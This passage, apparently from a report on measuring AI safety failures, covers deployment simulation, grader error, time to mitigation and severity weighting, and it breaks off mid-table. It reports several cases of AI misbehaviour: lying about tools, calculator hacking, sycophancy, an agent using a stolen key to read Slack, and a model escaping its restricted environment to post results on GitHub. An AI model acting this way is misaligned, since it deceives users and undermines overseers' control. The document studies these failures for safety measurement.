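A steady rate of false flags also hides progress. If the true violation rate halves from 0.02% in one model to 0.01% in the next, the rate measured by the grader above falls by only 8%, from 0.118% to 0.109%. A change in the detection rate can also make a model look safer than its predecessor when it isn't. If the grader catches 90% of one model's violations and 60% of its successor's, the measured rate of real violations falls by a third even if both models behave the same way.

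### What a clean sample proves

Sometimes a grader finds no violations at all. The true rate could still be above zero, and the rule of three says how far above. If a fraction p of replies are violations, the chance that n independent replies contain none is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate compatible with a clean sample, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

> (1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

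A sample of 100,000 replies with no violations is therefore consistent with a violation rate of up to 0.003%. On a service that sends a billion replies a day, that rate would mean 30,000 violations daily. The rule also assumes that the grader would have caught any violation in the sample. If the grader catches only half of violations, the limit doubles to 6 ÷ n.

Finding a kind of failure that nobody has defined yet takes more than one example. Williams and colleagues assumed that their automated audit would notice any new type of misbehaviour that occurred at least ten times in about 700,000 conversations with GPT-5.4, and they allowed for up to ten new types. On those assumptions, finding nothing new ruled out types that occur in more than about 0.003% of conversations, a limit nearly seven times as high as the rule of three would give for the same sample. The only real success supporting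 the audit's sensitivity was its retrospective discovery of calculator hacking in a simulated release of GPT-5.1.

### How Deployment Simulation works

Prevalence normally becomes known only after release, when users have already met the failures. Williams and colleagues developed Deployment Simulation to estimate it beforehand. The method has five steps:

1. Researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
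2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet.
4. The researchers add any important new kinds to their list and fix the grader's instructions. The share of replies that the grader flags is the forecast.
5. After release, the same grader labels real replies from the new model, and the researchers compare the results with the forecast.

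For example, if GPT-5.2 had answered a question about a headache, the researchers would delete its answer and have GPT-5.4 write a new one. Because the questions come from real users, the sample reflects ordinary use and gives the model few clues that it is being tested. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of simulated conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4, the researchers forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, 11 involving disallowed content and nine involving deception or other misaligned behaviour. They registered their forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the model's release, then replaced them on 20 April after improving the simulation. The reported forecasts were therefore finished after the release, but the researchers didn't look at the real results until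 21 April.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Over three releases, 13 rates of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes (92%), while OpenAI's hard test prompts correctly predicted seven (54%). With smaller changes included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the hard prompts in 16.

The gap is partly due to one weak test. Three of the hard prompts' six misses involved extremism, where every model had a 0.0% failure rate, so the test could not predict a direction. Without those three cases, the simulation is right in nine out of ten and the hard prompts in seven out of ten. Ten cases are too few to say how large the simulation's advantage is.

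The researchers had registered the hypothesis that their simulation would forecast violation rates for GPT-5.4 more accurately than a baseline that assumed every rate was unchanged from GPT-5.2. They scored each forecast by how improbable it made the observed number of violations. The simulation did better in 11 of the 20 categories but slightly worse on average (p = 0.66), so the data did not support the hypothesis.

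A few common behaviours decided that average:

| Behaviour, per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |

The simulation's forecast for lying about tools was very accurate, and assuming an unchanged rate would have missed the threefold rise. Its forecast for calculator hacking was 21 times too low, so OpenAI would have expected the problem to nearly disappear, but it tripled. The simulation also missed a rise in replies that encourage emotional reliance. The 92% excludes that category because the hard prompts had no comparable test for it.

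Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation beat the no-change assumption in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed at least 1.5-fold. But selecting those categories guarantees that the no-change assumption is off by at least 1.5-fold in each one, and a laboratory deciding whether to release a model doesn't know in advance which rates will change.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median forecast error of a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 per 100,000 would typically produce a forecast of about 7 or 15. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated and real versions of ChatGPT, including the tools available to the model. The researchers found this by having GPT-5.4 redo replies in its own conversations, where any gap from the real rate had to come from the simulation. With a perfect reproduction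 of ChatGPT, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. These results are encouraging because engineers can improve a simulation more easily than they can predict what users will ask.

Later forecasts have been hard to check. By July 2026, OpenAI had changed the simulation so much that it could not fairly test the GPT-5.5 forecasts it had published in April. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it predicted that disallowed mental-health replies would fall from 0.03% to 0.02% and disallowed sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07%. OpenAI judged only these two changes statistically significant, using a threshold of 0.1, and did not correct for the number of categories tested. In ten such comparisons, chance alone would produce about one significant result, so either change could be noise.

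### Conversations left out

The ChatGPT rates cover only part of the traffic. Williams and colleagues excluded:

- users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models
- Temporary Chats, which ChatGPT doesn't save to a user's history
- conversations with file attachments
- business customers on ChatGPT Enterprise
- other companies' products that use the models through OpenAI's programming interface
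- Codex, OpenAI's coding agent
- OpenAI's own employees

They also studied only the models that reason before answering, so the rates don't cover the default model that OpenAI updated in October 2025.

The excluded conversations may well be riskier. People might choose a Temporary Chat for the subjects they least want recorded, and a companion app built on OpenAI's models could attract lonelier users than ChatGPT does. Readers can't correct for this because the published figures don't include the amount of excluded traffic or its failure rate.

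The simulation also replaces only one reply. If a new model flatters users more than the old one, it may lead them over many messages into conversations that the old model's records don't contain. In preliminary experiments, the researchers simulated several turns and found no meaningful improvement in the estimates.

OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million, but it would occur 100 times a day in a service with a billion daily conversations.

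It would take a random sample of 30 million conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-10-million failure even once. If the grader wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless conversations, reviewers would have to sort through 30,000 false alarms to find about three real cases. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for it afterwards, as Pinterest does with posts. That should help with dangers that software can recognise in advance, but not with failures that arise only when a new model has abilities the old one lacked.

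### A public substitute for private logs

Outsiders can't run this kind of simulation on ChatGPT's private logs. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tested whether they could instead use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. WildChat's users agreed to share their conversations in exchange for free access to older OpenAI models. Sheahan and Carroll, who both work on Deployment Simulation at OpenAI, had five newer models rewrite the last reply in about 100,000 of these conversations, then compared the failure rates with those in real traffic.

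The public data worked better than one might expect given the age of the conversations. In the main study, which covered three of the models, the average forecast was off by a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent ChatGPT conversations. WildChat also identified which of two models would have the lower failure rate 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Individual forecasts could still be far off, with 95% of them across the five models falling within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. That is accurate enough to separate common failures from rare ones, but not to verify a company's claim that it has halved a rate.

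Predictions from WildChat were least accurate for agent-related failures, such as lying about tools or falsely claiming to have finished a task. WildChat conversations are mostly short and rarely involve tools, and 3% of the sample consisted of a single greeting. Sheahan and Carroll say errors were about 37 times as large for the six agent-related categories as for the others. That is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6-fold for misaligned behaviour, since six of the eight categories in that average are agent-related. The two figures must average the errors in different ways. A separate score that accounts for small samples also showed significantly worse predictions for the agent-related categories, so the weakness is real, but its size is unclear.

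Outside researchers usually can't see a model's chain of thought. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for misaligned behaviour only slightly, from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold, but roughly tripled errors for concealed uncertainty. A confident answer alone gives the grader little evidence of the model's uncertainty.

Researchers can also use a public dataset to compare rival companies' models on the same conversations. Sheahan and Carroll tested 15 models from four laboratories on 10,000 WildChat prompts and asked GPT-5.4 Thinking whether each reply contained anything misaligned. For the 11 models that also had scores from Petri, an auditing tool developed at Anthropic, the two rankings were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.973. Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that an OpenAI grader may favour OpenAI's models. A second grader produced nearly the same ranking, but it was also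 an OpenAI model. The agreement with Petri is better evidence against favouritism, although both methods may mainly detect ordinary errors rather than the dangerous behaviour Petri was built to find.

### Simulating agents

Agents are harder to simulate than chatbots because their actions change their environment. A coding agent may make hundreds of calls to outside tools in one session, and running an unreleased model on live systems could cause the damage researchers want to forecast. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model simulate the tools' responses. They tested the result by showing a judge one real and one simulated session and asking which was real. At first, the judge picked the simulation 11.6% of the time. When the model simulating the tools could consult the original session, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only network services, this rose to 49.5%,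 close to the 50% expected if the judge couldn't tell them apart.

OpenAI used this method to compare GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on internal coding tasks. Its monitor flagged more serious misbehaviour in 34 of 54,218 tasks (0.063%) for Astra and in 73 (0.135%) for Sol. The gap is too large to be due to chance. However, either rate could be much too high, because a monitor that wrongly flagged 0.06% of tasks would produce about 33 false flags. OpenAI's published examples suggest that some flags were correct. In one, Astra took a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages without asking.

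Two other findings complicate the comparison. Astra's reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions. Excluding tasks where either model voiced this suspicion didn't remove Astra's advantage, but a model can suspect a test without writing it down. OpenAI also found that Astra's chain of thought contains less evidence of misbehaviour, which makes violations easier to miss. Missed violations could explain the whole gap only if the monitor's catch rate for Astra's violations was less than half its rate for Sol's. That seems unlikely for serious misbehaviour such as deleting data, which is visible in the agent's actions, so Astra probably did behave better.

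### Anthropic's rates for Claude

Anthropic has published rates from its own traffic, though they measure something different. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgment or take over personal decisions. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations and a stronger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe".

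Anthropic reported severe potential to distort a user's view of reality in 0.076% of conversations, or roughly 1 in 1,300. In some of these, Claude told users that they were right about being under surveillance or that they were prophets. About 1 in 300 conversations showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, for example in an acute crisis. Like OpenAI's 0.15%, this figure measures exposure, not how well the chatbot responded.

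"Potential" is a looser standard than harm, because a transcript rarely shows what the user did next. Sharma and colleagues found evidence that users had adopted and acted on distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations. They consider this a lower bound, since people who regret following Claude's advice may never return to say so.

The graders were reasonably accurate, but the published checks don't rule out large errors in the rate of severe cases. The screening model kept almost 90% of conversations with moderate or severe problems, so the rates miss about a tenth of them. More than 95% of the stronger model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but a moderate case wrongly rated severe still counts as a success by that measure. If such mistakes affected 0.04% of conversations, they would account for half of the cases rated severe.

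These figures can't show whether Claude is safer than ChatGPT. Claude's 0.076% rate of severe reality distortion is about 15 times GPT-5.4's rate of reinforcing delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs, but Anthropic counts conversations and OpenAI counts replies. Anthropic counts a long conversation even if only one reply in it is bad. Its definition also includes giving fabricated information, which OpenAI tracks separately and finds far more often than replies that reinforce delusions.

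The rates behind Anthropic's averages also vary widely by subject. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle but in under 1% of those on software development. Software development made up about 40% of all conversations, so an increase in its share alone would lower Claude's overall rate.

Users don't necessarily object to these failures. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. A company that relied on complaints would tend to miss these failures. The share of such conversations rose between late 2024 and late 2025, particularly after May 2025, but the data come only from people who chose to leave feedback. Sharma and colleagues can't tell whether Claude changed or the people rating it did.

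## Time to mitigation and reach before removal

Two chatbots with the same violation rate can do very different amounts of harm if one company fixes a failure in a day and the other takes a month. Time to mitigation measures how long a failure lasts, and reach before removal is the number of exposures to it in that time.

### Where the clock starts and stops

An analyst can measure time to mitigation from the release of the faulty system, the first harm, the first report or the company's acknowledgement of the problem. The measurement can end at a partial fix, which makes the failure rarer or milder, or at a full fix, which stops it. One failure can therefore have eight different times to mitigation.

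In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made it sycophantic. The model flattered users, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them into impulsive actions. The dates in OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) allow several clocks to be compared:

| Clock starts | Clock stops | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Rollout begins, Thursday 24 April | Partial fix, late on Sunday 27 April | 3 to 4 days |
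| Rollout begins | Rollback complete, about Tuesday 29 April | About 5 days |
| Problem becomes clear to OpenAI, Sunday | Partial fix | Less than a day |
| Problem becomes clear to OpenAI | Rollback complete | About 2 days |
| Rollback begins, Monday 28 April | Rollback complete | About 24 hours |

The partial fix was a change to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives with every conversation. Counting from when it recognized the failure, OpenAI could truthfully say that it responded within a day, while a critic counting from release could truthfully say that it took five. Time from release is the right measure for judging harm, because users are exposed to the failure from that moment. Time from recognition measures how quickly the company's engineers work, and a company that never looks for failures can do well on it.

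Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), a notice from the UK's media regulator, explains that British law requires platforms both to try to minimise how long the most serious illegal content is present and to take it down swiftly once they know about it.

Some response-time metrics stop at a point before the problem is fixed. In May 2026, the social network X promised Ofcom that it would review suspected terrorist and hate content within 24 hours on average, and 85% of it within 48 hours of a user's flag, according to News4JAX's *UK media regulator says X promises to crack down* (2026). X met its targets, but The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reports that Ofcom still had serious concerns about how effectively X removed such content. A reviewer can look at a post within an hour and wrongly leave it up. The legal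 deadlines for reporting AI incidents, covered earlier, also apply to telling a regulator, not to fixing the problem.

### What a median leaves out

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms to publish the median time they take to act on a notice of illegal content. *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure* (Truong, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports that most platforms gave medians below 24 hours for 2024. TikTok put its time at "under seven hours", according to The Star's *TikTok reaches 159 million monthly active users in Europe* (2025). The figures were hard to compare until the European Commission standardised the format from July 2025. Platforms published their first reports in that format in February 2026.

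A quick action may be a decision to do nothing. In the period The Star describes, users reported 122,913 items to TikTok as illegal, and it acted against about 28% of them. Many of the other reports may have been mistaken. Tests by outside groups are more worrying, because experts choose what to report. INACH's *digiQ’s 2025 Annual Hate Speech Monitoring report* found that TikTok took a median of half an hour to assess notices from digiQ, one such group, but left nearly 80% of the content online, including incitement to violence. Facebook's median was 41 days. Platforms removed over 85% of the illegal content that came through special channels for expert organisations, so ordinary users could learn little about their own chances from a median for those channels.

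A median also doesn't show how long the slowest cases took, and those cases can cause most of the harm. Suppose a platform removes 90 posts after 2 hours, with 100 views each, and 10 posts after 30 days, with 50,000 views each. The median is 2 hours, and it would still be 2 hours if the 10 slow posts had stayed up for a year. Those 10 posts account for 500,000 of the 509,000 views, or 98%.

An analyst can calculate a post's delay only once it has ended, so time-to-removal figures leave out posts that nobody detects. Suppose the same platform also has 20 violating posts that it has missed. If it finds and removes them after a year, its mean delay rises from about 3 days to 63, so better detection makes the platform look slower. An analyst can avoid this by treating undetected posts as still live, as medical researchers do with patients who outlive a study. That requires a random sample of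 everything on the platform. Prevalence is also estimated from such a sample, so it includes failures that time to removal leaves out.

#### Measuring from the moment of posting

Truong and colleagues measured removal delays from the time users posted the content. They analyzed 512,569 decisions from an EU database in which platforms record each moderation decision, covering all those from 2024 that five platforms had explicitly based on illegality. They estimated the mean delay by fitting a curve based on the assumption that every post has the same chance of removal each day.

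| Platform | Decisions | Estimated mean time from posting to removal |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 90,409 | 6 days |
| Facebook | 8,613 | 31 days |
| Instagram | 3,005 | 87 days |
| Snapchat | 2,142 | 136 days |
| YouTube | 408,400 | 286 days |

The difference between a mean and a median explains little of the gap between these delays and the medians of a few hours, because TikTok's 6-day mean still implies a median of about 4 days on the fitted curve. Truong and colleagues infer that much of the delay passes before anyone detects or reports the content. Social Media Today reports that TikTok removed 96.3% of the content it took down for breaking its rules before any user reported it, so measuring delay from a user's report would leave out nearly all of those removals.

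The true means are probably longer, because more posts stayed up for very long periods than the curve predicts. The ranking of platforms is misleading because about 92% of YouTube's decisions concerned copyright, where the mean was 276 days. For hate speech, the mean was 12 days on YouTube and 10 on TikTok. YouTube was much slower on child endangerment, with a mean of 88 days against 1 day on TikTok. The sample is also unusual, since platforms base more than 99% of their moderation decisions on their own rules rather than the law.

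### From time to reach

Reach before removal adds up the exposures for as long as the failure is live:

> reach before removal = views in the first hour + views in the second hour + … + views in the last hour

For most posts, the early hours count for much more than the later ones. If a post's hourly views halve every h hours, then removing it after T hours prevents this share of its lifetime views:

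> share prevented = 2^(−T/h)

A post removed after one half-life has already had half its views, after two half-lives three-quarters, and so on. Schneider and Rizoiu (2023), in *The effectiveness of moderating harmful online content*, quote typical half-lives for six platforms, which give very different results for a 24-hour deadline:

| Platform | Half-life of a post | Views prevented by removal after 24 hours | Removal time needed to prevent 90% |
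|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter (now X) | 24 minutes | Practically none | 4 minutes |
| Facebook | 105 minutes | 0.007% | 16 minutes |
| Instagram | 20 hours | 44% | 3 hours |
| LinkedIn | 24 hours | 50% | 4 hours |
| YouTube | 8.8 days | 92% | 32 hours |
| Pinterest | 3.75 months | 99% | 17 days |

Twenty-four hours is 60 half-lives for a post on Twitter and about a ninth of a half-life for a video on YouTube. On the simple formula, a 24-hour removal deadline would therefore prevent almost all of the reach on YouTube and almost none on Twitter.

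Putting a platform's average delay into the formula gives the wrong answer, because the fastest removals prevent a disproportionate number of views. If YouTube removed every hateful video after exactly 12 days, it would prevent 39% of their views. If the delays instead followed the curve that Truong and colleagues fitted, with the same 12-day mean, the formula becomes:

> average share prevented = 1 ÷ (1 + 0.69 × mean delay ÷ h) = 1 ÷ (1 + 0.69 × 12 ÷ 8.8) ≈ 51%

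### How much late removal achieves

Real posts prompt other posts, and they don't fade by half at regular intervals. Schneider and Rizoiu modelled this as a chain of infections, in which each post leads to further posts at a declining rate. They fitted the model to 479,051 tweets with the hashtag #climatescam and 278,899 with #americafirst or #americansfirst, all from the second half of 2022.

In the model, deleting posts after 24 hours reduced harm by 29% for #climatescam and 13% for #americafirst, although the median half-lives were only about 7 and 14 minutes. If responses halved steadily at those rates, deletion after a day would be pointless. They tail off much more slowly, which partly explains the reductions. The paper's formulas imply that about 14% of the direct responses to a typical #climatescam post come after the first day.

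Deletion also prevents the responses to those responses. A typical #climatescam post led directly to 0.75 others. If each of those led to another 0.75, and so on, the chain would contain this many posts on average, including the original:

> 1 ÷ (1 − 0.75) = 4

Deleting each post after 24 hours lowers the average number of further posts it leads to from 0.75 to about 0.648, which cuts the total by 29%, to 2.84. Late deletion did more against #climatescam than #americafirst, even though #climatescam posts faded faster. Each #americafirst post led to only 0.44 others, so deleting it prevented fewer later posts.

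The 29% reduction is measured against a total that includes the original post, which deletion comes too late to prevent. Among the responses alone, the reduction is about 39%. But the model assumes that moderators find every harmful response and delete it exactly 24 hours after it appears, which no platform manages. Schneider and Rizoiu also counted posts rather than views, and used the two hashtags as examples of potentially harmful discussion without checking whether individual tweets were illegal. Their paper describes 24 hours as the EU's deadline, but the DSA requires only that platforms act "expeditiously".

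Truong and colleagues tested a much wider range of delays in a simulation of 10,006 users, linked as real Twitter users were. At each step, users could post something new or reshare something from their feeds, and each illegal post had a fixed chance of being deleted from every feed. The researchers ran the simulation 70 times for each setting and compared the results with runs with no removals.

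Removing illegal content with an average delay of under 9 hours cut its spread by 95% to 100%. With an average delay of one day, views and the number of people reached both fell by only about 60%. Beyond 46 days, removal had a negligible effect on the share of illegal content in users' feeds.

The 60% is much higher than Schneider and Rizoiu's results for the same delay. One reason is that an average delay of one day includes many posts removed within hours, while Schneider and Rizoiu deleted everything at exactly 24 hours. Neither result is a general estimate of what a one-day deadline would achieve.

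Truong and colleagues' evidence doesn't support their conclusion that removal on YouTube, at its present speed, has no significant effect. They applied YouTube's 286-day mean time to removal, which comes mostly from copyright cases, to a simulation of Twitter. The simulation also omits recommendations from accounts that a user doesn't follow, and such recommendations can keep an old video in circulation. Their broader finding that the first hours matter most is consistent with the short half-lives of posts on Twitter and Facebook.

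Reviewers make more mistakes when they have to remove posts faster. In 2020, France's Constitutional Council struck down a law with tight deadlines, partly because platforms would have had to judge what was illegal without waiting for a court. Truong and colleagues suggest immediately removing only obvious cases and showing doubtful posts to fewer people until reviewers decide. A deadline that starts when a post is reported cannot shorten the time before the report, which seems to be most of the delay.

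### Flaws in a model do not fade

A post loses its audience, but a faulty chatbot gets as many new questions on its fourth day as on its first. Its reach grows steadily until someone fixes it:

> reach = messages per day × failure rate × days live

The service in an earlier example, with 1 billion messages a day and one failure per 100,000, would produce 40,000 failures in four days. Fixing the problem a day sooner would prevent 10,000 failures, no matter how long the fix had already taken, but removing a Facebook post on its fourth day instead of its fifth would make almost no difference to its reach.

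A partial fix reduces reach even when it doesn't shorten the time to a full fix. If a company stops 70% of 10,000 daily failures after three days and the rest after five, reach is 3 × 10,000 + 2 × 3,000 = 36,000, compared with 50,000 without the partial fix. The time to a full fix is five days either way, so that metric doesn't reflect the 14,000 failures prevented.

#### Releasing to a few users first

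A company can also limit reach in advance by releasing a model to a small share of its users. If only 1% of users have the model, the same flaw produces 400 failures in four days instead of 40,000.

That comparison assumes the company notices the flaw equally fast in both cases, but fewer users will usually produce fewer complaints. Suppose the company notices only after 1,000 failures and then needs two days for a fix:

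| | Full release | Release to 1% of users |
|---|---|---|
| Failures per day | 10,000 | 100 |
| Time until the company notices | 2.4 hours | 10 days |
| Failures during the two-day fix | 20,000 | 200 |
| Total time | 2.1 days | 12 days |
| Total reach | 21,000 | 1,200 |

The small release cuts reach by 94%, even though the failure lasts nearly six times as long. Judged only on time to mitigation, a company that released carefully would look worse than one that didn't. But a very rare failure may not appear in a small release, just as it may not appear in a small sample of traffic.

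OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a limited release that exposed failures earlier tests had missed. OpenAI gave its own staff access to a model built to work unattended for long periods, and the model began getting around security restrictions. The company paused access, turned the failures into new tests, added a monitor that could interrupt the model, and then restored limited access.

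However, limiting the number of users doesn't limit an agent's effects on people who don't use it. During an internal test on a public contest for training small language models, OpenAI's model was told to post its results only to Slack. It spent an hour finding a way out of its restricted environment and published the results on GitHub. OpenAI closed the post quickly, but other contestants had already seen it, and six record-breaking entries went on to cite it. The leaked method was harmless, but a leaked password could have spread the same way.

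### The Christchurch video

On 15 March 2019, a gunman broadcast his attack on mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, live on Facebook. According to the company's account in *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack* (Rosen, 2019), Facebook removed the video within minutes of hearing from the police. The video had fewer than 200 views during the broadcast and about 4,000 in total before its removal.

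Measuring from the first report would also make Facebook look faster, because nobody reported the video until 29 minutes after it began, 12 minutes after the broadcast had ended. The company's detection software hadn't recognised the attack. Facebook prioritised reports about recently ended broadcasts only when they concerned suicide, so this report went through a slower procedure.

But users had already copied the video. In the first 24 hours, Facebook blocked more than 1.2 million copies during upload, about 80% of those it found, and removed about 300,000 others after people had posted them. Rosen doesn't say how many views the 300,000 received. If they averaged 10 each, that would be 3 million views, 750 times as many as the original had.

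The time taken to remove the original therefore has almost no effect on the total harm. A measure of this failure should cover the spread of the footage in all its versions. Facebook found more than 800 visually distinct versions, some edited to evade detection and others filmed from a television or computer screen. The simulation by Truong and colleagues doesn't model such copies, because removing a post there deletes it everywhere.

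Some people suggested delaying all live broadcasts on Facebook, as television stations do. Rosen replied that with millions of broadcasts a day, a delay wouldn't solve the problem and would slow users' reports and the emergency response. His objection is reasonable if detection depends on viewers, but if software could recognise an attack, even a short delay would let it stop the broadcast before anyone saw it.

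### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

With the GPT-4o update, by contrast, OpenAI could replace the faulty model everywhere without tracking down copies, but the update had reached a very large audience within two days. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* puts ChatGPT's weekly users at 500 million.

That figure measures the size of the service, not the number of people harmed. OpenAI published no failure rate for the update, so nobody outside the company can calculate how many people the failure reached. If 1 in 1,000 weekly users had received a reply that encouraged a bad decision, that would have been 500,000 people.

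OpenAI had first tried the update on a small number of users, in an A/B test that compared their reactions with those of people using the old model. The trial did not catch the problem, and so did not limit its reach, because it measured whether users liked the replies, and people often like flattery. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company went ahead because users had reacted well.

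OpenAI afterwards added sycophancy tests to its release process and proposed an optional "alpha" phase in which volunteers would try some models early. Volunteers may be more experienced and less vulnerable than the average user, so they could still miss failures of this kind. A rollback can't undo decisions that people have made on a model's advice.

### Grok's images of real people

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI, answers requests publicly through an account on X. Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images* reports that X introduced a feature for altering real photographs on 29 December 2025. Users asked Grok to undress women and children in pictures, and the account posted the results.

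Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) found in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images between 31 December and 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine days. They estimated that at least 1.8 million of the 4.4 million were sexualised images of women, after software had classified 525,000 images and journalists had checked a selection.

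The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, put the total at about 3 million, but its count also included men and children and covered a slightly longer period. It used AI to help classify a random sample of 20,000 images. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 12,995 of these, or 65%, were sexualised. The group found 101 sexualised images in the sample that appeared to show children and estimated a total of 23,000 from them. Sampling error alone makes that estimate uncertain by about a fifth in either direction.

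The clocks for this case give very different impressions:

| Event | Date | Days since the feature appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Post from Grok's account admits "lapses in safeguards" | By 3 January | 5 |
| X limits image creation to paying users | 8 January | 10 |
| X bars requests for real people in revealing clothing | 14 January | 16 |
| Full fix | None confirmed by October 2026 | More than 9 months |

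*Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) quotes the admission, which came from the chatbot's own account and so may not count as an acknowledgement by the company. If it does, the first restriction came five days after the company acknowledged the problem. At the nine-day average of about 490,000 images a day, Grok would have posted some 2.4 million images in those five days, around a million of them sexualised images of women.

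Neither restriction fully fixed the problem. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The restrictions didn't cover Grok's separate app and website, where users could still make sexual images privately. Five months later, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that such images were still on the service. In October 2026, The News International repeated a Reuters finding that Grok made sexualised images even when users said the people in them had not consented, though the article doesn't date the tests. Ofcom's investigation was still open that month. An average based only on completed fixes would exclude Grok, just as takedown averages exclude undetected posts.

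#### Harm to the person in the picture

Reach is a poor measure of harm in this case because it counts viewers, while the main victim is the person depicted. An image that one user makes in the private app has a reach of one, but if that user is the victim's classmate or former partner, the image could harm her more than thousands of views by strangers would. More views can still add to the harm because they raise the chance that someone she knows will see the image.

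A better measure would start with the number of people depicted and the number of images of each. Researchers have made similar counts for Mr. Deepfakes, a now-closed forum for fake sexual videos, which hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023. The Grok estimates count only images, and one woman may appear in many of them. They also don't establish how many images showed real people who had not consented, so they can't serve as a count of victims.

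Making image creation private could greatly reduce reach without reducing the number of victims. Deleting a post doesn't remove any copies that people have saved. The delay that matters most to a victim begins when the image is created, and she may not find out about it until much later, if at all.

### Models that nobody can recall

OpenAI could withdraw its GPT-4o update because the model ran on computers it controlled. Some developers instead publish their models' weights, the learned numbers that anyone with suitable hardware can use to run the model. Roetzer of the Marketing AI Institute observed after the GPT-4o rollback that nobody can roll back an open model. The developer can publish a corrected version, but people can keep running the old one.

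Exposure to the flaw then declines only as users switch. Suppose an open model produces 1,000 failures a day when its developer publishes a correction, and half of the remaining use moves to the new version every 180 days. The old version will go on to produce:

> 1,000 × 180 ÷ 0.69 ≈ 260,000 failures

A hosted model with the same failure rate would produce 4,000 failures if its developer fixed it in four days. The larger figure, for a model that users install themselves, is optimistic for deliberate misuse. Someone who uses a model to make deepfakes has no reason to install a version that refuses, so that part of the exposure may never decline. The developer also can't tell how far the flaw has reached, because there is no central log.

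Open models have an advantage here because a faulty update spreads only as fast as people install it, whereas OpenAI's faulty update reached ChatGPT's users within two days whether they wanted it or not. People who run an open model can also keep an older version or repair the flaw without waiting for the developer. These options protect careful operators and their users, but not the people a malicious operator targets.

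A developer can reduce the risk by offering a model through its own servers for some months before publishing the weights, so that it can find and fix some failures while recall is still possible. For any flaw that surfaces after publication, the time to a full fix has no upper limit.

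## Weighting failures by severity

Reach before removal counts one exposure to a rude reply the same as one exposure to advice that leads to an overdose. The equation for total harm corrects this by multiplying each exposure by a severity weight, but somebody has to choose the weights. Like Facebook's list of priorities, most severity scales for AI incidents rank harms without assigning them numerical weights.

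### Ranking harms and adding them up

A scale of "mild, serious, critical" is ordinal: it gives the order of the levels but not the distance between them. An analyst could number the levels 1, 2 and 3, or 1, 50 and 10,000, and either would preserve the order. Three mild failures are as bad as one critical failure under the first numbering, but it takes 10,000 under the second. A weighted total makes sense only if the weights are additive, so that one failure with a weight of 20 is as bad as two with a weight of 10.

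A ranking is enough to apply a law that depends only on whether an incident is "serious". It can also settle some comparisons between companies. If one company has more critical failures than another, more that are serious or worse, and more overall, it has done more harm under any weights that rise with severity. *AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) proposes a harm metric that uses ordered severity levels instead of precise numerical estimates. That avoids false precision, but a ranking alone can't show which company has done more harm when one has more mild failures and the other has more serious ones.

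Suppose two laboratories handle the same number of conversations in a year. Laboratory A has 10,000 mild failures and 10 serious ones, while Laboratory B has 1,000 mild and 40 serious. If a mild failure has a weight of 1 and a serious one a weight of w, the totals are:

> A = 10,000 + 10w
>
> B = 1,000 + 40w

The two harm totals are equal when 30w = 9,000, so the break-even weight is 300. B has done more harm only if one serious failure is worse than 300 mild ones.

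| Weight of a serious failure | A's total | B's total | Which did more harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10,100 | 1,400 | A |
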